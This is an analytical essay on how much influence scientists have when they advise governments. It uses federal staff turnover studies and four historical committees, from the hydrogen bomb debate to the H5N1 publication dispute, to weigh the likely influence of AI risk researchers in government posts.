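Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis analysed the records of about 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011 in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, a 2016 working paper that became a journal article in 2021. They excluded the main defence departments, sensitive jobs, and political appointees, nearly all of whom leave when a new president arrives.

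Among the roughly 7,000 senior career managers, 7.7% left the government in an ordinary year and 9.3% in a new president's first year, a difference of about 110 people. Turnover in the lower ranks changed much less. Mid-level staff even became slightly less likely to leave, perhaps because departures above them opened up promotions.

Bolton and colleagues used expert ratings to identify agencies whose missions clashed with the president's politics, such as a liberal agency under a Republican. Senior managers at these agencies were more likely to leave, especially in the first three years. They were less likely to leave if the president had devoted much of the State of the Union address to their agency's subject. The estimated share of senior managers leaving within three years rose from about 20% to 26% when a new president took office, the agency's mission clashed with the president's politics,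 and its subject was low on the president's agenda.

Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and found large partisan swings among political appointees but no political cycle in the civil service. This conflicts less than it appears to with the effect Bolton and colleagues found, which was concentrated among a few thousand senior managers who would hardly show up in figures for the whole workforce. Spenkuch and colleagues also classified individuals by party, whereas Bolton and colleagues classified agencies by mission.

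These rates make the fact that Christiano stayed under a new president weaker evidence of his influence. Even among the most senior career managers, more than nine in ten stay through a new president's first year. If his post was like a career one, he would probably have stayed whether or not he had any influence. His case is still slightly unusual, because he had better outside offers than most civil servants.

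Measuring how often AI officials move to companies would require a full list of those who left government. A list of well-known people who joined AI companies would overstate the rate, because testers who return to universities rarely make the news.

An AI version of the turnover study would compare departures from testing bodies before and after a change of government. If staff left at the rates for senior managers, about eight of every 100 would leave in an ordinary year and nine in a transition year. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take around 4,800 people in each of the before and after groups. With 100 people in each, about the size of the UK institute's technical staff, the departure rate would have to rise from 7.7% to about 21% to be detected with the same probability. The researchers would need everyone's start and end dates and contract terms.

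### Counting decisions instead of people

A study could make up for the small number of appointees by examining their individual decisions. Bertrand and colleagues based part of their analysis on more than 190,000 lobbying reports, in which a single lobbyist could appear many times. Similarly, ten AI risk researchers who each made 50 recommendations would provide 500 cases.

Five hundred recommendations from 10 advisers would contain much less information than one recommendation from each of 500 people, because an adviser's recommendations succeed or fail partly for the same reasons. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases per person and *r* is the correlation between cases from the same person. With 50 recommendations each and a modest correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 10.8, so the 500 recommendations are worth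 about 46 independent ones. If a comparison group of the same size had 50% of its recommendations accepted, the AI risk researchers would need about 77% of theirs accepted for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers could begin some of this counting without access to confidential advice. AI companies' safety documents already list vulnerabilities that the UK institute found in their models. If the companies also published which ones they fixed, and when, researchers could compare the institute's success with that of other outside testers. But this would measure the institute's influence on companies rather than ministers.

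## Scientists in earlier government posts

Historians of science advice can read the advice itself, which people who study AI appointments cannot yet do. The American government has declassified most of the papers on its early nuclear committees, and two biology committees did much of their work in public. All four committees compared here gave scientists a chance to warn about a dangerous technology from inside the government that was funding it.

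### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer

The 1946 law that created the US Atomic Energy Commission also gave it a General Advisory Committee, whose nine members the president appointed. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, chaired the committee from 1947 to 1952. President Truman needed scientists like him because hardly anyone else understood the weapons. In a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote that on technical matters the committee's advice "had almost always been controlling".

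The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Several physicists and Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, then called for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years, but all eight members present opposed an all-out programme. Six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the promise to depend on the Soviet Union making the same one. They argued that each side could probably detect the other's tests from a distance, so the agreement would not need inspectors.

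In the same report, these scientists asked for more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. Nor had Truman chosen them for their doubts about the hydrogen bomb. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that Oppenheimer, Fermi and the Harvard president James Conant had all supported work on it until that autumn, though Oppenheimer and Fermi had opposed it for a time after the war. The selection problem is smaller here than with the AI appointments, because the government could not have predicted the advice it received from its advisers' records.

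The commissioners sided with the committee by three to two. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, the memorandum that Lilienthal (1949) sent to Truman as the commission's chairman, the commissioners wrote that their role "should be more than that of experts" on cost and feasibility. The military chiefs disagreed and wanted the committee to supply only expertise. According to the encyclopedia article *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, they warned the defence secretary that the scientists had gone outside their jurisdiction by suggesting strategy.

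Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting with Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence. He asked whether the Russians could build one. The three men said yes, and he said the United States had no choice. In a letter in the *President's Secretary's Files* (Truman 1950), he formally ordered only a study of whether the weapon was feasible, but in March he secretly approved preparations for producing it.

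Historians disagree about why the advice failed. Galison and Bernstein conclude that scientists on neither side swayed Truman or the secretary of state, Dean Acheson. They also trace the project to scientists, who had kept the idea alive since 1942 and put it on the agenda by bringing it to politicians. Bundy put more weight on secrecy and on the committee's conduct. Nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to develop their proposal, and Rabi later regretted that the committee had left the lobbying to the other side. Bundy thought that Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, but that he never received a third, a ban on testing hydrogen bombs.

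They also differ over whether the three men advising Truman knew before the meeting about Klaus Fuchs, a spy who had worked on the American bomb. Herbert York, a physicist and historian of the decision, believed they knew. Galison and Bernstein found no evidence of this from the time. They think the case mattered later, by pushing Truman towards the March order.

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (Scientific American, 1975), York judged the committee's advice "basically correct". He argued that America could have waited for a Soviet test and still caught up. Even if he was right, that would show the committee's good judgement rather than its influence.

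The committee's members still had some power after losing the argument, because other physicists followed their lead. Norris Bradbury, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, complained in March 1950 that Oppenheimer was "neutral" about recruitment and that one Harvard physicist would not come unless Conant indicated it was appropriate. The government could not build the bomb without physicists, so it had a reason to make concessions to them, as in Selznick's informal co-optation. But the Korean War began that June, and in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design. Fermi, Rabi and Hans Bethe, another prominent opponent, all ended up working on the weapon.

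Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 and remained a consultant. In 1954 a review board recommended by two votes to one that he lose his security clearance, and the commission agreed by four to one, according to Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security clearance review*. His contract had one day left. The charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and old Communist associations. Bundy noted that the board's chairman dismissed the hydrogen bomb charge as irrelevant but still wanted advisers to have a "genuine conviction" that the country needed the strongest possible offensive forces. History News Network's *Grudges Were Behind the Drive To Topple Oppenheimer* attributes the case mainly to personal enmity. Whatever their motive, his opponents used his advice against him. Collin Burns, by contrast, lost his post in 2026 over a former employer, before he had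 given any advice.

The committee itself survived, with Rabi in the chair.

### The president's scientists, from Sputnik to Nixon

President Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House partly to calm the public. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to the Eisenhower Library, the next month Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of MIT, as his science adviser and moved an existing advisory committee into the White House. It became the President's Science Advisory Committee.

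These scientists had a real say, at least for three years, whereas Selznick would have predicted a committee with prestige and little influence. In *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, Rigden (2007) writes that they had direct access to Eisenhower until he left office in January 1961, and calls this a "short chapter". This is close to a pure case of temporary access, although the committee lasted another 12 years.

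The committee is best known for its work towards a ban on nuclear tests, which the Atomic Energy Commission and much of the Pentagon opposed. In early 1958 a group under Bethe studied whether the United States could detect secret Soviet tests. Its report went to the National Security Council in March and made no recommendations. After the committee met in Puerto Rico in April to discuss the report, Killian told Eisenhower that halting tests would benefit the United States. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, credits the committee with making significant arguments about why to limit tests and how to verify a ban. But the Soviet Union had just stopped testing unilaterally, so Washington was under heavy pressure to respond regardless of the committee's advice.

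That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that monitoring was possible. New data from American underground tests then showed that they had been too optimistic. *Letter From Killian to Herter* passed on the committee's view that the government needed to understand such technical problems better. Eisenhower never got his ban, and the treaty that President Kennedy signed in 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where detection was easiest, but allowed them underground. Public fear of fallout and the Cuban missile crisis had made both governments more willing to sign. The scientists' work therefore explains what the treaty covered better than it explains why there was a treaty.

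The ban relied on detection from a distance, as Fermi and Rabi had proposed in 1949. Rabi also sat on Eisenhower's committee, so he may have helped bring advice that Truman had ignored to a later president. Anyone judging the General Advisory Committee's influence in 1954 would have missed this.

Under President Nixon, committee members gave unwelcome advice in private and then argued for it in public. In *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”*, Richard Garwin, a physicist on the committee, lists a March 1969 report to Nixon on the supersonic transport, a planned American rival to Concorde, followed by testimony to Congress. The report was unfavourable, but Nixon backed the aircraft anyway. Garwin testified against it, and Congress ended its funding in 1971. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the 1974 book *Advice and Dissent* by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, quotes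 a supporter of the aircraft who complained that some of the same people had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

Another chapter, *Invoking the Experts*, deals with Safeguard, Nixon's missile defence system. John Foster, a senior Pentagon official, suggested that an expert panel had found the equipment fit for the job. Sidney Drell, a panel member, replied that the panel had not made the recommendations Foster attributed to it. In *PSAC Strategic Military Panel Comments on Minuteman ABM Defense*, Lynn (1970) privately told Henry Kissinger that a panel of the science committee considered Safeguard's components inferior to alternatives for protecting missile silos. The government built one Safeguard site anyway and took it out of service in 1976.

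The scientists lost both arguments inside the White House but won one of them in Congress. This is evidence that public criticism can sometimes achieve more than discreet advice. But the criticism also contributed to Nixon's decision, announced in January 1973, to abolish the committee and the science adviser's office.

The official explanation for the abolition was that the office had been so successful that other agencies could now coordinate their own research. William Baker, a Nixon supporter, gave this explanation to reporters, according to Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels* (1973). The Federation of American Scientists instead blamed the committee's habit of "calling the shots as they see them". A historical thesis, *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, also attributes the abolition to scientists' public dissent.

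Guyford Stever, who took over some of the adviser's duties, considered it simplistic to blame the abolition on missile defence (*In War and Peace*, 2002). He traced the scientists' decline to the Kennedy years, when Bundy enlarged the National Security Council's staff and the scientists lost their near-monopoly on security advice inside the White House. They took on subjects such as food and pollution, where their answers were less decisive, and President Johnson's staff lost confidence in them during the Vietnam War. The timing supports Stever, since the worst public disputes came two to four years before the abolition. So does the fact that the same plan closed two unrelated White House offices. But Stever also recalls that the committee's name was "anathema to the White House", which suggests that the dissent mattered.

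Several of the committee's projects continued after it ended. Stever credits the White House scientists with first recommending an arms control agency, which existed from 1961 to 1999. In 1976 Congress passed a law re-establishing a White House science office, which Michael Kratsios now runs.

### The biologists who wrote their own rules

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different species, because the resulting organisms might spread disease. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to set up a committee to examine the danger. NIH had the new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee draft safety guidelines, and published them in 1976. Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, explained that the guidelines set two requirements for each type of experiment, "physical containment"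 (laboratory barriers and procedures) and "biological containment" (using organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory).

The committee only advised, but NIH could withdraw grants from anyone who broke the rules. A researcher who carried out the first human gene transfer experiments abroad in 1980 later lost NIH funding, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014). Johnson (1982) reported to Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that other federal funders had adopted the rules and most companies followed them voluntarily.

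NIH and most of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee wanted the research to continue safely, so this case lacks a clear conflict with the government. Any conflict was with outsiders who wanted stricter controls, including members of Congress who proposed a law in 1977 but failed to pass one. *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* (Hammond, 2020) describes the arrangement as scientific "self-regulation". A sceptic could argue that biologists accepted mild rules to avoid stricter ones.

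NIH relaxed the rules in stages from 1978, as none of the feared epidemics occurred. Haas expected a real community of experts to change its position when the evidence contradicted its fears, and these scientists largely did. This supports Haas less than it appears to, because the rules restricted the biologists' own work, which gave them a strong reason to want the rules removed. But in 1982 the committee rejected a proposal to make the rules voluntary, which self-interest alone would not explain.

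The loosening was uneven. BioCentury's *RAC reborn as NExTRAC to advise NIH on safety, ethics* (2019) refers to "decades of waxing and waning authority". The committee had started to review gene therapy trials, and NIH strengthened its oversight after Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in one in 1999, as Young recounts in a medical newsletter. In 2019, NIH ended these reviews, saying they duplicated other regulation, and gave the committee a new name and a broader advisory role (NIH, 2019).

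Hammond regretted the change. When NIH first proposed it, James Wilson, the editor of a gene therapy journal, called it retirement "After a Job Well Done" (Medical Xpress, 2018). Wilson had run the university institute that conducted the trial in which Gelsinger died, so he was not a neutral judge of whether such trials needed less review. The laboratory guidelines were still in force after the change, more than 40 years after the first members drafted them.

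### The bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, created in 2004, advises the American government on biological research that others could misuse. In autumn 2011 it examined two unpublished papers, one by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. Both researchers had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. The National Institutes of Health had helped fund both studies.

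In December the board recommended that journals publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the work, and that vetted experts get the full versions. The government accepted the advice and passed it to the journals. But in February a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication, and Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded the research, asked the board to reconsider in light of new data. MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues* recounts these events. On 30 March 2012, the board unanimously recommended full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and, by 12 votes to 6, full publication of Fouchier's after further revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The health secretary agreed three weeks later.

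One of the six, Michael Osterholm, accused officials of arranging the reversal. In a leaked letter, he wrote that they had picked the agenda and speakers to produce it, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. The officials' most important step was to remove the board's earlier compromise, restricted release. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* explains that members could then choose only full publication or none. A member who still preferred to withhold the details might therefore have voted to publish, so the 12 votes do not show that 12 people had become less worried.

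There is also evidence that the science persuaded members. The authors had revised both papers, and Fouchier had clarified that ferrets infected through the air did not die. The vote on Kawaoka's paper was unanimous, so Osterholm must have supported publishing it and seen a real difference between the two papers. Pressure and new evidence probably both influenced the members.

The government issued a new policy on risky biological research on 29 March, the first day of the board's meeting. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NSABB Policy Update* (2012) notes that the policy covered federally funded work and informed the board's vote. Officials must have been drafting the policy for some time, but the December alarm very likely sped it up. If so, the policy was the board's most lasting effect that year.

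The board then did almost nothing for about two years. In 2014 it lost 11 of its original members, including Osterholm, according to the blog Avian Flu Diary, which cited an account in *Science*. All had served for years, so the government may only have wanted new people. Three months later the government paused funding for some experiments of this kind.

### The comparisons with AI

Christopher Nolan, who directed *Oppenheimer*, said in 2023 that leading AI researchers called the present their "Oppenheimer moment". The comparison fits a scientist who helps create a dangerous technology and then warns the government about it, but it fits the politics less well. In 1949 the hydrogen bomb was a government project that the president could order or refuse. Companies build frontier models, so an adviser who persuades a president still has to find a way to control the companies. Arguments about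 China closely resemble Truman's question about whether the Russians could build the bomb, and they could defeat a call for restraint in the same way.

The physicists also had a form of power that AI risk researchers in government mostly lack. Los Alamos needed the people whom Oppenheimer and Conant could influence. A government testing body does not build the models, so development would continue if its staff refused to work. Researchers still at the companies are in a position more like the physicists'.

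People who hope for voluntary restraint are drawn to the biologists' example. The biologists debated their rules in 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and in 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a meeting there that produced a list of principles for AI. But the 1975 meeting mattered because NIH turned its conclusions into conditions for the grants that most of the researchers depended on. AI companies do not depend on government grants, so the closest modern equivalent is the threat of fines behind the EU's Code of Practice.

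### Scoring the four committees

The scores below run from 0 (no sign) to 3 (strong evidence). They are judgements, and a historian could reasonably change several of them by a point.

| Committee | Lasting influence | Temporary access | Expertise supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee | 1: overruled on the hydrogen bomb, though its idea for verifying a test ban returned | 3: nearly always heeded until 1949, much less afterwards | 3: guided work on atomic weapons, an aim the government already had |
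| President's Science Advisory Committee | 2: helped to shape the test ban and new agencies | 3: strongest under Eisenhower, gone by 1973 | 2: much technical work on missiles and satellites |
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | 3: its guidelines lasted more than 40 years | 1: did not depend on one patron | 2: wrote detailed rules for a purpose NIH shared |
| Biosecurity board | 1: probably hastened a new research policy | 2: first advice accepted, then reopened after three months | 1: officials wanted its judgement more than technical work |

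The recombinant DNA committee's influence score rests on the generous assumption that NIH would not have found other biologists to write similar guidelines. If it would have, the score should be 1 or 2. The committee's members were the obvious people to write the rules, but the biologists' warning had already persuaded NIH to act. The two nuclear-era committees had more eminent members and better access to presidents, yet their advice was easier to ignore because no procedure obliged anyone to apply it. Four cases are too few to establish that procedures matter more than prestige, but Stever's account of what happened once the White House had other security advisers also supports that view.

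### How famous cases mislead

Historians wrote about Oppenheimer because he lost his security clearance, and about Nixon's scientists because Nixon dismissed them, so these committees are not a random sample. Suppose 200 committees advise a government and 20 end in an open clash. If historians write about half of the committees that clashed and 5% of the rest, they will cover 10 that clashed and 9 that did not. More than half of the committees they cover will have ended in a clash, although only a tenth of all committees did.

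The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed* reports that George W. Bush's administration dismissed the whole committee that advised the State Department on technical aspects of arms control. Its chairman was Garwin, who about 30 years earlier had testified against the aircraft Nixon supported. Few people outside arms control remember the dismissal, probably because it did not involve a famous decision or public hearing.

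The missing cases could bias the comparison in either direction. Some forgotten committees presumably changed policy without a fight, while others met for years and changed nothing. Leaving out the first kind makes scientists look less influential than they were, and leaving out the second makes them look more influential. Accounts of a single committee can be incomplete in the same way. The General Advisory Committee is famous for the one major piece of advice that Truman rejected, but Bundy's remark implies that the government accepted many technical recommendations that almost nobody discusses.

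These cases are also all American, and all four bodies were advisory, so they provide little evidence about executive posts such as Jade Leung's. Each case concerned a danger that sounded dramatic enough to attract writers. A committee on dam safety might be a better guide to how officials normally treat technical warnings.

A fairer study would start from a list compiled without regard to outcomes. The American government has kept a public database of its advisory committees, which number about 1,000 in a typical year. Researchers could select 50 that dealt with a technological hazard, then record what each recommended, what officials did within five years and how the committee ended. They would have to choose the committees before reading about them and report the results for all 50, including the uneventful ones.
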